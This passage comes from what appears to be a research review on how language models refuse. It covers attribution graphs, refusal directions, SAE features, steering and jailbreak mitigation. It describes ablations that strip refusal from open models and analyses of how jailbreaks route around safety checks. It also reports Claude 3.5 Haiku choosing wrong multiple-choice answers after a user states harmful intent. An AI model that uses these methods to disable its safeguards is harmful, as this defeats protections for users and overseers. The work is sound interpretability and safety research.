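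Two interventions supported this explanation. Suppressing the group of features that promote the word "bomb" cut the activity of the group that promotes "making" to 1 per cent of its original level. Haiku then continued the sentence with identifying or detecting particular people or groups, which it also refuses to do. Suppressing the refusal group made the "making" group completely inactive, and the model wrote "bomb detection", which describes the question correctly but isn't a topic it normally refuses.

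The sentence was still a refusal after the second intervention because its opening words had not changed. The refusal features seem to have influenced what the model declined to discuss, while the words already written were enough to keep it declining. Refusals and all other replies share an output path that includes continuing a sentence grammatically, so this result strongly supports the weak reading of reuse. It supports the strong reading less, because grammar helped sustain the refusal but what started it remains in the error nodes.

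An appendix to the note shows that a feature's public example texts can omit harmless text that activates it, which makes it harder to sort features into ordinary and harmful ones. One feature appeared from its examples to be specifically about making bombs, but Chen and Lindsey wrote more varied prompts and found that it was also active on usernames, computer code and an emoji. A question about the slang meaning of "bomb" activated it at 113.5 per cent of its highest level in the public examples, compared with 89.3 per cent for a phrase about making a bomb.

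### Content features that feed the refusal direction

Because of the error nodes, it is unclear what first activates a refusal signal. In *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, Lee and colleagues (2025) worked backwards from the refusal direction in the chat version of Gemma-2-2B. They calculated a gradient, which measures how much activity along the refusal direction would change if earlier activity changed slightly. They then looked for SAE features that pointed the same way as the gradient.

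The researchers wrote three harmless requests close to the border of refusal: how to hug a person strategically, how to run a laboratory experiment on a new bacterium, and how to get a client to pay for a service. The model answered all three. The features with the greatest predicted influence concerned sexual content for the first request, death and infectious disease for the second, and danger and scams for the third. Adding one of these features to the prompt could make the model refuse, usually for a matching reason. With the infectious-disease feature, for example, it cited a potentially dangerous pathogen. On the hugging request, features for social gestures, farewells and greetings had a predicted influence in the opposite direction.

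A feature for infectious disease presumably also helps the model answer medical questions. If so, an ordinary topic feature can push towards refusal, as the strong reading predicts. But Lee and colleagues added the features at about their highest natural activity, on requests the model would otherwise have answered. This shows that the features can cause a refusal, but not that they cause the model's usual refusals. A strong scam feature may make a question about payment look like a request for help with fraud. Retained refusals also involve requests the model already refuses, and Lee and colleagues suspect that their method would work less well on those, since the refusal signal may already be close to its maximum.

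A commenter on the forum post objected that the wording of a refusal is weak evidence of its cause, because a model may start to refuse and only then produce a justification. Haiku's response to the detection question gives this objection some support, since its stated reason for refusing concerned an act that was not in the request. The gradient and the steering results are better evidence than the matching topics.

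### Withholding the right answer

A model can also withhold help without refusing in words. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of November 2025, Purvi Goel and three colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 two-option multiple-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When a statement that the user intended harm came before each question, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent, about what guessing would achieve.

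Attention is made up of parallel units called heads. At the token where the model is about to answer, a head computes a query, along with a key for each earlier token. The better a key matches the query, the higher that token's attention score and the more information the head copies from it. In an ordinary multiple-choice question, a feature for needing an answer contributes to the query, and a "correct answer" feature contributes to the key at the right option. Heads that respond to this match copy the right letter to the token where the model is about to answer.

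Anthropic's researchers first checked whether the harmful statement changed which option the model represented as correct. The "correct answer" feature became weaker overall, but in 93 per cent of cases it was still more active on the right option. They then considered whether the heads selected the right letter and a later step reversed it. They ruled this out because the heads' attention scores were often higher for the wrong option.

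The interference came from a feature labeled "refuse and redirect". In a broad collection of text, this feature is active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. When it appears in the query, its negative interaction with harm-detection features in the keys lowers the attention score of any option that carries those features. As an invented example, suppose the right option normally scores 5 and the wrong one 2. If the interaction lowers these scores by 4 and 0.5, they become 1 and 1.5, and the head passes on the wrong letter.

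In a typical answer-selection head, the interaction between the two kinds of feature was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs. The refusal feature had almost no direct interaction with the "correct answer" feature. Suppressing the refusal feature restored accuracy to 93 per cent, and so did suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads.

Changing harm detection had less consistent effects. Weakening the harm-detection feature on the right option did not reliably restore the correct answer, but strengthening it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81 per cent. The researchers suggest that many features across several layers may represent harm, so weakening one would not be enough. They also could not fully describe how the refusal feature interacted with the parts of the activity that their dictionary did not reproduce.

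This differs from feature reuse as defined earlier, because there is no evidence here that "refuse and redirect" contributes to ordinary answers. The shared components are the attention heads, which select the right answer to a harmless question but often fail to select it after a statement of harmful intent. The feature could therefore be specific to refusal while the behaviour still depends on components used to answer questions. The same heads may also play a role in other behaviour, since the researchers found similar negative interactions with features for lists of medical symptoms, where Haiku tends to send the user to a doctor. The base model still answered every question correctly after the harmful statement, so the withholding depends on later training, though some of the components involved may predate that training.

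### From single prompts to many

All of these Anthropic results come from one closed model, and the jailbreak results come from a handful of prompts. Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call their examples existence proofs. Anthropic asks readers to treat both *Circuits Updates* like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. The graphs can therefore show that ordinary features sometimes help sustain a refusal, but not how often. Larger matched-prompt studies can measure frequency better, though they are usually less detailed.

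Lindsey and colleagues also examined direct refusals more broadly, building graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts and ranking features by their average influence. Several dozen features were consistently influential when the assistant refused, and these were strongly connected to one another. Features for particular dangers, such as backdoors in hacked software, fed into more general features for harmful requests. This recurring group suggests that refusal has some features of its own, even if it also draws on features for conversation and grammar.

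Others have since applied graphs to other models and larger sets of replies. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) merged graphs from many replies to people who had disclosed suicidal thoughts. They also calculated a refusal direction from general harmful and harmless instructions, none about suicide or self-harm, and found that it contributed to refusals of these disclosures. As with the detection question, a mechanism associated with harmful requests was active even though nobody had made a harmful request.

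*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) compares the shapes of graphs. Successful attacks had an average of 67.5 more forks, where one node feeds two others, and fewer sequential chains of nodes. The paper concludes that jailbreaks create parallel routes around sequential safety checks. Counts of shapes are weak evidence for this conclusion, because a fork can belong to any computation and a longer prompt can produce more forks just by making the graph larger.

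Outside researchers cannot build new graphs for Haiku because its weights are not public, but they can build them for open models with the software announced in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe this software in *circuit-tracer* as a library for finding, displaying and verifying such circuits. Researchers could use it to trace many pairs of "make" and "detect" requests and then suppress the same grammatical and conversational features in the refusals and the helpful answers.

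## Evidence from comparing which features are active

An attribution graph covers a single prompt, so it can't show how often refusals and helpful answers overlap. Other researchers compare many replies, either by sorting their text or by averaging the model's activity over groups of prompts. The text sets a minimum for the overlap, because if a refusal contains a passage of ordinary help, the model must have some way of writing such passages while refusing.

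### Help inside refusals

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* tested 16 models on the same 200 harmful prompts, and they refused in 77 per cent of cases. In 55 per cent of the refusals, the model offered to help with something else, and in 39 per cent it provided a safer alternative, such as general information or support resources. A single refusal could do both. The figure for alternatives is less certain because the AI judge that labelled the replies agreed with human labels 83 per cent of the time on alternatives, compared with 96 per cent on offers.

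Suppose a model declines the bomb request and then explains how to report a suspicious package. To write the explanation, it presumably needs much the same features as when a user simply asks how to report one, since it would be strange if the model had a second set for giving the same advice after a refusal. The survey covered only text, so it didn't test this directly. The overlap would support the weak reading of reuse but not the strong one, because features that help to write the advice needn't have helped the model to refuse.

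Explanations rarely came before the refusal in the survey, and offers of help usually come later in the reply. This order matters because, if refusals often opened with help, features of helpful replies would be active when the model begins to refuse.

Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) counted refusal openings more directly in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*. They were trying to prevent the drop in refusals that occurs at high temperature, a setting that makes word choice more random. Their method generates the start of the model's most likely reply and compares it with a list of known refusal openings. Across seven open models, 8,512 of the most likely replies were refusals, and the list missed 715 of them in at least one run. Two AI annotators sorted the missed refusals by their first clause.

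| How the refusal opened | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A refusal phrase on the list | 7,797 | 91.6% |
| Deflection, such as sympathy or a request for context | 263 | 3.1% |
| An objection to the request | 188 | 2.2% |
| A refusal worded differently from the list | 181 | 2.1% |
| An offer or the start of an answer, then a refusal | 31 | 0.4% |
| An offer or the start of an answer, with no explicit refusal | 29 | 0.3% |
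| A different opening when the model ran again | 23 | 0.3% |

In 29 of the 31 replies that began helpfully and then refused, the refusal came before any of the requested content. Typically the model offered to help with the general topic and then said what it would not write. Howard and colleagues could not add "I can help" to their list because too many replies that aren't refusals also open with it. Whatever features promote those words must therefore be active at the start of both kinds of reply. This is the clearest overlap in the text, but it is rare. Two small Gemma models produced 24 of the 31 examples.

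Most of the internal comparisons use small open models, whose refusals can be especially formulaic. For example, 87 of 91 refusals by Qwen2.5-7B on one set of harmful prompts began "I'm sorry, but I". In the survey, Llama-3.1-8B gave no reason in 77 per cent of its refusals, while Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92 per cent. Models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90 per cent of refusals, but by early 2026 the figure had fallen to 0–4 per cent. Features found in a model that mostly refuses with a stock apology may not be the ones that matter for refusal in a newer model.

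A feature can also follow the stock phrase more closely than the refusal itself. Howard and colleagues looked at the first four tokens of replies that Qwen2.5-7B wrote at high temperature. One late-layer refusal feature was active at 56.1 per cent of those tokens when the reply repeated the model's usual opening, and at 26.3 per cent when it used a different opening from the list. Both groups of replies began as refusals, so a researcher who relied on this feature would largely be measuring a difference in wording.

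### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues tested whether refusals have one internal cause by comparing 11 sets of prompts in three chat models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some sets involved crime, hate speech or other harm. In others, the user asked for things the model could not do, left out necessary information, or treated the model as a person. For each set, the researchers subtracted mean activity on 32 harmless prompts from mean activity on 32 prompts that called for a refusal.

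In Gemma-2-9B-IT, the directions for different categories of prompts differed considerably. The cosine similarity was 0.92 between crime and hate speech, but −0.06 between incomplete requests and a set from a test of excessive refusal. Many pairs fell between 0.4 and 0.6. Directions computed from different samples of prompts in the same category usually had a cosine similarity above 0.95, so sampling error does not explain the differences between categories.

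The intermediate cosines are harder to interpret because ten of the 11 sets drew their harmless prompts from the same pool. If the average activity for crime refusals, incomplete requests and harmless prompts lay at the three corners of an equilateral triangle, the two kinds of refusal would be no closer to each other than to the harmless prompts. Yet the directions from the harmless corner to the other two would be 60 degrees apart, giving a cosine of 0.5. A value near 0.5 is therefore weak evidence that two kinds of refusal have anything in common.

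Steering gave more uniform results. With strong steering, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 92 per cent of both harmful and harmless prompts. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act like a single control over whether the model refuses, and differ mainly in how it refuses. In Gemma, the direction from requests beyond the model's abilities always produced refusals about what the model can't do, while the crime direction produced mostly refusals about safety. The styles were less distinct in Llama. The refusal rates are also similar partly because they are close to the maximum of 100 per cent. At a weaker setting, the direction from incomplete requests made Gemma refuse 47 per cent of harmless prompts, while the crime direction made it refuse all of them.

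The researchers then turned to SAE features in Gemma, using dictionaries of 16,384 features at three layers. For each feature, they calculated

Δ = share of refused prompts on which it fires − share of answered prompts on which it fires

and kept the 1,000 features with the highest Δ in each set. Between 878 and 893 features, depending on the layer, appeared in all 11 lists. Joad and colleagues call these a reusable core of refusal features, with a smaller number of others that reflect particular topics and styles.

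The size of this core may be misleading. In a similar dictionary for the same model, Khindkar and Povarova found only about 91 features active at a time. Joad and colleagues took all their measurements at the same chat-template token, so a few hundred features might account for nearly all the activity there. The rest of each list of 1,000 would then be features that were inactive on every prompt and so had a Δ of zero. If the ranking always broke these ties in the same order, the same inactive features would appear in all 11 lists.

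The number of features two lists share also bears little relation to how similar their directions are. The lists for incomplete requests and excessive refusal shared 849 features at the layer where their directions had a cosine of −0.06. The lists for crime and for a separate set of unsafe requests shared only 789, although their directions had a cosine of 0.89.

Steering with far fewer features gives better evidence for common features. The researchers averaged the directions of the ten highest-ranked features in each set and steered the model with the result. This raised refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, while random features had much weaker and less consistent effects. So a few features can push the model towards refusal, whether or not the core contains hundreds.

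They also tested whether removing one kind of refusal direction would remove the others. In Gemma, ablating the direction for any one kind ended at most 14.1 per cent of refusals in a mixed test. The main results section says that ablating a direction from prompts sampled across all 11 sets ended 81.1 per cent. According to the appendix, however, that figure comes from the best of five runs of a recipe that selected short questions with clear refusals. The plain mixture averaged 45.8 per cent, and its best run reached 73.6 per cent. The different kinds of refusal seem to share a component, but how much of refusal it explains depends heavily on the choice of prompts.

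The comparison always used answered harmless prompts only as the group to subtract. The "shared core" is shared among kinds of refusal, and Δ favours features that are rare in helpful answers. The results therefore don't show whether the core also contributes to helpful answers.

GPT-4 labeled one core feature "Missing-input/external-content requests" on the combined data, but linked it to malware on the crime prompts and to transcribing attached media on the prompts beyond the model's abilities. The feature might represent a general kind of request, which would make it a good candidate for reuse. But each label is based on the 20 prompts with the highest activity in a collection built to study refusal, so we can't tell from these labels whether the feature is also moderately active on ordinary requests, such as one for a cake recipe.

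### Refusing from ignorance and refusing for safety

The cosines in the 11-type study are harder to interpret because the refusal types share one pool of harmless prompts. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave each kind of refusal its own matched controls. They wrote 213 groups of four prompts on the same topic and in the same form. In one group, two prompts might ask for the phone numbers of an invented person, which the model can't know, and a real private individual, which it shouldn't give. The other two prompts, the controls, would ask for the numbers of people or things that the model can help find.

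The study covered three chat models and a version of each trained further in both kinds of refusal. The researchers kept a group of prompts only if all six models refused the first two and answered the controls. This makes the comparison clean but leaves out borderline cases.

For each of the two kinds of refusal, Son and colleagues subtracted activity on the controls from activity on the refused prompts to get a direction. The two directions were most alike between a quarter and half of the way through the network, where their cosine was 0.70 to 0.79, depending on the model. They also split each direction into a part common to both and a part specific to that kind of refusal, and report lengths of 0.92 to 0.95 for the common part and 0.32 to 0.39 for the specific part. These lengths follow from the cosine, so they aren't additional evidence. If two vectors of length 1 have cosine c, the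 part of each along the line midway between them has length √((1 + c)/2), which is 0.94 when c = 0.75.

The researchers also trained a simple classifier to separate one kind of refusal from its controls, then applied it to the other kind. Classifiers trained on safety refusals were right about refusals from ignorance 81 to 86 per cent of the time. Those trained on refusals from ignorance were right about safety refusals only 58 to 63 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Most of what marks a safety refusal is therefore also present in a refusal from ignorance, but safety refusals lack much of what marks a refusal from ignorance.

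The reasons for refusing became distinct mainly in the last layers. At the final layer, the common direction promoted words such as "sorry" and "regret", while the difference between the two kinds of refusal separated words about available information from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". Son and colleagues describe the model as first committing to refuse and later specifying the grounds. But the classifiers' results were uneven in early layers too, so some information about the kind of refusal is present well before the model puts it into words. The late separation may also be large partly because activity generally grows through the network, since the projections were not corrected for length.

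The common direction also suppressed "yes", "sure" and "certainly", which often open helpful answers. Refusals and answers therefore lie at opposite ends of this direction, so their openings compete. A reused feature would instead contribute to both. Steering along the directions did make models refuse some of the controls, with a large effect in the retrained Llama and a small one in the retrained Gemma.

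The controls here match helpful replies more closely than those in any of the other comparisons. But the study compares the two kinds of refusal with each other, and the two kinds of control with each other. Testing for reuse would also require finding what a refusal has in common with its own control before the subtraction.

Kazei also studied single features in refusals from ignorance. One of them, the "As of my knowledge cutoff" feature, also fires before about half of the wrong answers. When Kazei steered Qwen3-1.7B with only this feature, for all 30 wrongly answered questions in the test the most likely first word became one that opens a refusal. The other features in the refusal direction, such as apology and hedging, were not needed for this effect. But the earlier experiment with the whole direction showed that a refusal opening does not guarantee a complete refusal.

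The opening feature is closer to reuse than a feature that fires only in refusals, because it also fires in wrong answers, which are still attempts to help. However, the analysis compared refusals only with wrong answers, leaving out the 235 correct ones, and nothing suggests that the feature improves the answers in which it fires. It may only indicate that the model nearly opened with a refusal. All 147 refusals in the dataset also concerned events after the model's knowledge cutoff, so the result may not generalise to requests for help making bombs.

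### Harm and refusal at the end of the prompt

Results also depend on which token's activity researchers measure. Each token's activity can depend only on that token and earlier ones, so the last token of the request is the first whose activity can reflect the whole request. The chat-template tokens come next, and the model predicts the first word of its reply at the last of them. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that models encode harmfulness mainly at the end of the request and refusal at the end of the template.

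The same template tokens follow a harmless request, such as one for a cake recipe. At these tokens the model has to prepare a helpful opening, so features that choose the form of a reply could well serve both refusals and helpful answers. All the feature comparisons above measure activity at or near this position, which is a reasonable place to look for features of the output but a less suitable one for features that recognise the content of the request. Joad and colleagues accept this limit and leave the earlier tokens to future work.

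However, the division between the two positions is not complete. Howard and colleagues trained a classifier to identify ten categories of harm, such as violence or harassment, from activity at the last prompt token of Qwen2.5-7B. Given one prompt from a category and one from outside it, the classifier ranked the prompt from the category higher about 94 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. So information about the kind of harm reaches the token where the model prepares its reply. A feature that separates refused from answered prompts at that token might represent harm, refusal or both.

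Joad and colleagues have data that help to separate the two. They sorted prompts by whether they were harmful and whether the model refused them, which allows the usual subtraction to be split into two steps:

refused harmful − answered harmless = (refused harmful − answered harmful) + (answered harmful − answered harmless)

The first bracket compares harmful prompts with one another, so it mostly reflects refusal, while the second compares answered prompts with one another, so it mostly reflects harm. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, the direction from the first bracket had a cosine similarity of only about 0.47 with the usual refusal direction, so the usual direction contains a good deal besides refusal. The split isn't perfect, because the harmful requests that a model answers are probably milder or less obvious than the ones it refuses.

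Another comparison subtracted harmless prompts that the model answered from harmless prompts that it wrongly refused. The resulting direction was almost at right angles to the usual one, with a cosine of about 0.10. The cosine should be higher if a single set of refusal features accounted for every refusal. The result again suggests that the usual direction depends heavily on harmful content, although wrongly refused prompts were scarce in some of these comparisons and their direction was less stable than the others.

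A classifier that predicts refusal accurately doesn't show what the model itself uses to refuse. From activity at the last prompt token, Howard and colleagues ranked prompts by likelihood of refusal almost perfectly in all seven models. In Qwen2.5-7B, "sorry" became the leading candidate for its place in the reply only about four fifths of the way through the network, which fits the idea that refusal is expressed late. But refusal can also be predicted fairly well from the wording of the request. Kazei found that classifiers using internal activity outperformed those given only information about the question by 16.3 percentage points in Gemma 2 2B, 7.4 in Qwen3-1.7B and 2.2 in Llama 3.2 3B. The last difference was within the noise.

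### Why subtraction misses shared features

Nearly all of these studies subtract activity on answered prompts from activity on refused ones, which cancels whatever the two have in common. Written in terms of features, the refusal direction is

r = (ā₁ᴿ − ā₁ᴬ)d₁ + (ā₂ᴿ − ā₂ᴬ)d₂ + …

plus whatever the dictionary fails to reproduce. Each āᴿ is a feature's average strength on refused prompts, and each āᴬ is its average strength on answered prompts. Suppose a model had four features at the last template token, with these invented averages:

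| Feature | Refused | Answered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Apology | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| User wants instructions | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Friendly tone | 1 | 3 | −2 |

The instructions feature is the strongest in both groups, yet it doesn't appear in the refusal direction. If the four directions are at right angles, ablating r leaves this feature unchanged. A researcher could then remove refusal without harming ordinary answers and conclude that the two use different features, even though both use the instructions feature, which the ablation didn't affect. The friendly-tone feature is also active in refusals, but the subtraction makes it seem to oppose them.

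Comparing how often features fire is even less sensitive. Suppose the instructions feature rose to 7 on refused prompts and stayed at 5 on answered ones. The difference in means would be 2, so the feature would be part of the refusal direction. But if it fired on every prompt in both groups, its Δ would still be zero, and the ranking that Joad and colleagues used would miss it. Howard and colleagues also excluded features that were active on more than 80 per cent of prompts. This filter is sensible for finding features specific to refusal, but it removes the most widely shared features.

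A feature can be equally active on harmful and harmless requests and still matter for refusal. In the earlier rule s = 6hg − 4, the feature g has a strength of 1 on both the bare harmful request and the bare harmless one, so its average difference is zero. But the model can't refuse without g, whose effect on s depends on h.

Matching prompts more closely makes the problem worse. When Son and colleagues give a refused prompt and its control the same topic, form and purpose, they can be more confident that the remaining difference concerns refusal. But the subtraction also removes any features that represent the topic, form and purpose, which are the ones a refusal would be most likely to share with an answer. A larger sample wouldn't help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of a difference that is zero for those features.

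Finding reuse would require a third group of prompts, which could be messages that mention dangerous or ordinary subjects but ask for nothing, such as a pasted news report, in the same chat template. Researchers could then look for features that are more active on both refused and answered requests than on these messages. In the invented example, the instructions feature might have a strength of 0.5 on a news report, which would make it stand out in both comparisons. These features would still be only candidates, and researchers would have to ablate each one to find out whether it matters to refusals, to answers or to both.

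## Evidence from altering refusal and checking ordinary answers

Ablations would best support separability if they produced a double dissociation, a term from the study of brain injuries. If one patient loses speech but still recognises faces, speech may just be easier to damage. If another patient loses face recognition but still speaks, that explanation can't account for both cases, and each ability probably depends on something the other doesn't need.

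For refusal, a double dissociation would require one ablation that stops the model refusing without making its helpful answers worse, and another that makes the answers worse without stopping the refusals. This would show that refusals and answers each have some part of their own, but they could still share features. In the invented rule s = 4h + 2g − 5, removing the harm feature h stops the refusals without affecting the cake recipe, and removing a baking feature would spoil the recipe without affecting the refusals, even though the "answer this request" feature g contributes to both.

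### Two kinds of refusal in one model

The clearest result of this form separates two kinds of refusal. Khindkar and Povarova ranked features in Gemma-2-9B-IT by how much more active they were on harmful requests than on factual questions. They made a similar ranking for questions about the model itself, then removed the top 250 features in each ranking in turn.

| Features removed | Harmful requests refused | Questions about the model refused | Factual questions refused |
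|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Harm features | 55% | 100% | 0% |
| Self-reference features | 95% | 35% | 0% |
| Random features | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The samples are so small that, with 20 harmful requests, a fall to 95 per cent is one lost refusal. The counts also come from a program that recognises typical refusal phrases, and half of the dissociation looks much weaker when a language model judges the replies. Without the self-reference features, the judge found that formal refusals of questions about the tested model fell from 65 to 40 per cent, but deflections rose from 35 to 50 per cent. Only 10 per cent of the replies did neither, so the tested model still withheld the information in most cases. The judge's results support the other half of the dissociation better. Without the harm features, 25 per cent of replies to harmful requests neither refused nor deflected, compared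 with none before.

The study checked only whether the model refused the factual questions, not whether its answers got worse. They may have, because the list of harm features included many that were not specifically about harm. Of the 15 highest-ranked, three had labels directly about harm, four concerned subjects such as biology procedures, programming and security credentials, and another four concerned the general organisation of text. A stricter test would be to remove these features and then ask the model for help with a laboratory procedure or a computer program.

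In an early layer, the top harm features mostly stood for ordinary how-to concepts, including step-by-step guides, DIY and chemical reactions. The strong reading of reuse predicts features of this kind. But they may have ranked highly because most of the harmful prompts asked for instructions, while the harmless ones asked for facts. Removing these early features changed almost nothing. The model still formally refused 95 per cent of the harmful requests and deflected the other 5 per cent.

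This counts somewhat against the strong reading, but a null result at one layer is weak evidence. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) reports a similar null result at an early layer of a model that accepts speech. Activity there separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, yet removing the difference had about a seventieth of the effect it had at a later layer. Removing it from several neighbouring layers at once did shift the balance between refusing and answering. The how-to features in Gemma could likewise matter only in combination with similar features in other layers.

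Late in the network, the top harm features concerned apologies, regret and safety warnings. Removing them weakened refusals of harmful requests and also made the model somewhat more forthcoming about itself. Some of its refusals changed from "I cannot provide" to impersonal warnings that the request was dangerous. Khindkar and Povarova argue that refusals of harmful requests and refusals to talk about itself use separate circuits, because their features have different effects at different depths. But removing the late features affected both, which suggests that they still share part of how the model expresses refusal. It remains untested whether a helpful answer that includes an apology or a safety warning uses the same late features.

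### The cost of strengthening refusal

Developers usually want to strengthen refusal, but an early attempt suggested that doing so damages ordinary answers. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues held one refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, at a fixed high value. At the stronger of two settings, the model refused 96 per cent of the unsafe prompts in one test set, up from 58 per cent, and 68 per cent of the safe prompts, up from 6 per cent.

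The model also became much worse at questions it did not refuse. Its MMLU score fell from 68.8 to 36.0, where guessing would give 25, and its score on school mathematics fell from 82.5 to 35.6. The researchers found no refusals among the benchmark answers, and the losses extended to subjects unrelated to danger. On the multiple-choice questions, the steered model chose option C far more often than any other. The milder setting still lowered the MMLU score by about 10 points, and steering a refusal feature in Llama 3.1 8B lowered that model's score by about 9.

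O'Brien and colleagues found that steering with a feature for Western philosophy sometimes lowered benchmark scores more than steering with the refusal feature did. In one reply, the model claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The researchers therefore attribute the losses to the limitations of feature steering in general, although their abstract suggests that refusal features may be deeply entangled with general ability. Their prompting results also suggest that a model can refuse more without losing knowledge. A standing instruction to consider safety raised refusals of unsafe prompts from 58 to 70 per cent, with hardly any change in MMLU or mathematics scores.

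If the method caused the damage, a better method should cause less. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, tested one called CC-Delta on four chat models. CC-Delta compares feature activity on the words of a harmful request with and without a jailbreak framing around it. It selects the features that change consistently between the two, then shifts their activity back towards its level without the framing. It usually adjusts tens or hundreds of features, whereas O'Brien and colleagues forced a single feature to a high value.

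The researchers used twelve fixed attacks and one that adapted its wording to the model's replies. They measured utility as the average of three scores, for MMLU, instruction following and fluency. The table gives the results on the twelve fixed attacks when none of the three utility scores could fall by more than ten points. All scores are out of 100.

| Model | Safety | Utility | Following instructions | MMLU |
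|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 → 63.3 | 74.2 → 70.7 | 65.7 → 56.4 | 56.8 → 55.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 → 70.5 | 84.4 → 80.5 | 81.1 → 71.9 | 72.3 → 69.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 → 74.1 | 84.2 → 80.3 | 84.5 → 77.7 | 68.2 → 67.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.3 → 70.4 | 84.7 → 79.5 | 80.2 → 72.8 | 74.3 → 73.7 |

Safety rose by 6.5 to 17.1 points and utility fell by 3.4 to 5.3. The adaptive attack was harder to resist. Under the same limit on utility, safety against this attack rose by 6 to 19 points but stayed below 37 in every model.

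MMLU scores fell by less than 3 points in all four models, which weakens the case that strengthening refusal must damage knowledge. But the models became consistently worse at following instructions, so resisting jailbreaks may still rely on features used in ordinary answers. Jailbreak prompts often consist of instructions, and features that help a model resist them may also make it less responsive to harmless instructions. However, steering without a sparse autoencoder also made the models worse at following instructions, so some of the loss could come from steering disturbing the models in general.

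Assogba and colleagues suggest that earlier attempts failed because they used only a few features and relied too much on automatic labels. Reliance on labels can't explain the result from O'Brien and colleagues, who chose their feature by testing whether it changed refusals. But the choice and number of features seem to matter. When the CC-Delta researchers skipped both steps of their selection method in Llama, steering in the same dictionary gave high safety but ruined utility.

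The labels of the features CC-Delta selected may also reveal little about what those features do. In Llama, the highest-ranked feature concerned freedom of speech and assembly, which is plausibly related to refusal. Others among the top 25 had labels about musicians, health-conscious drinks and objects in the Java programming language. The jailbreak framings reduced the activity of all 25, and 19 of them were never active inside a framing in the training examples. A feature for drinks seems unlikely to help a model refuse, so either the labels are poor or these features do something less obvious.

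### Punctuation among the features that refusal needs

Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, encountered the same puzzle when they searched Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B for sets of features that refusal depends on. For each harmful prompt, they collected features that pointed in nearly the same direction as the refusal direction. They tested these in small random groups and kept a group if removing it substantially changed the probability that the reply would begin with "I".

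Ablating the resulting sets made Llama comply with 70 per cent of 861 harmful prompts and Gemma with 33 per cent. A separate classifier judged compliance, so refusals that had only lost their opening "I" did not count. When the researchers ablated equally large sets of random active features, Llama complied with none of the prompts and Gemma with five, so the selected sets do matter for refusal.

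The paper reports that most of the features in both models concerned punctuation or programming, but its table for Llama gives a smaller share.

| Label group in Llama | Features |
|---|---|
| Punctuation | 22 |
| Harm, violence or safety | 7 |
| Sexual themes | 7 |
| Support or guidance | 5 |
| Programming | 4 |
| Morality | 3 |
| Uncertainty | 3 |
| Miscellaneous | 59 |

Punctuation and programming make up 26 of the 110 features, or 24 per cent. Punctuation is the largest named group, three times the size of the harm group. Prakash and colleagues suggest that such features may encode general grammatical structure, or that the texts used to label them were unsuitable. They associate the five features for support or guidance with helpfulness, so these are the most interesting candidates for reuse.

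These counts are hard to interpret because of how the researchers selected features. Offers of help also begin with "I", so a feature that promotes the first person could pass the filter even if it had nothing to do with harm or the decision to refuse. A punctuation feature on the chat template could also pass if removing it disturbed the start of every reply. The check for real compliance doesn't resolve this, because the researchers applied it to each set as a whole. A set could remove the refusal even if several of its features only affect "I".

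A better filter would also measure how much each feature changes the probability of "I" on harmless requests that the model answers in the first person. A feature specific to refusal should have a much larger effect on harmful requests than on these, while a general feature for beginning a sentence should affect both kinds of request. General features that passed the original filter could still contribute to refusals, but that would be reuse in the weak sense.

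The labels are another source of doubt. Prakash and colleagues asked three people to match a sample of features to categories of harm, using the labels and example texts. Their choices matched the categories that actually activated the features only 13 per cent of the time. Activity on harmful prompts is also a poor guide to whether a feature is connected with refusal. Of 23 randomly chosen features that were active on at least one category of harm, 15 were active on all five.

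The study also measured how well the models predicted ordinary text after the ablation. The usual measure is cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. Lower values are better.

| Change to the model | Llama, instruction data | Llama, general text | Gemma, instruction data | Gemma, general text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.79 | 2.46 | 1.88 | 3.40 |
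| Refusal direction removed | 1.78 | 2.46 | 1.93 | 3.46 |
| Feature sets removed | 2.17 | 3.35 | 1.83 | 3.55 |

Removing the refusal direction made little difference in either model. Removing the feature sets hardly affected Gemma, but it raised Llama's loss on general text by 0.89. Llama's geometric mean probability for the correct token therefore fell to less than half its previous value, since e^0.89 is about 2.4. Prakash and colleagues understate this change by describing the loss as slightly higher.

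In Llama, the same ablations weakened refusals and made the model worse at ordinary text. This is close to what the strong reading predicts, but there are two other possible explanations. Each set may contain some features that matter only for refusal and others that matter only for ordinary text, with no single feature that matters for both. The study also doesn't report the loss for random sets of the same size, so removing any similar number of features might have done comparable damage.

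### Features that switch on after an ablation

Some of the features that Prakash and colleagues found, 77 in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma, were completely inactive on the prompts where refusal seemed to depend on them. When the researchers left these features out of the ablation, Llama complied with 372 prompts instead of about 600, and Gemma complied with 103 instead of about 280. Removing an inactive feature shouldn't affect the reply, so they concluded that these features switch on when the ablation removes others.

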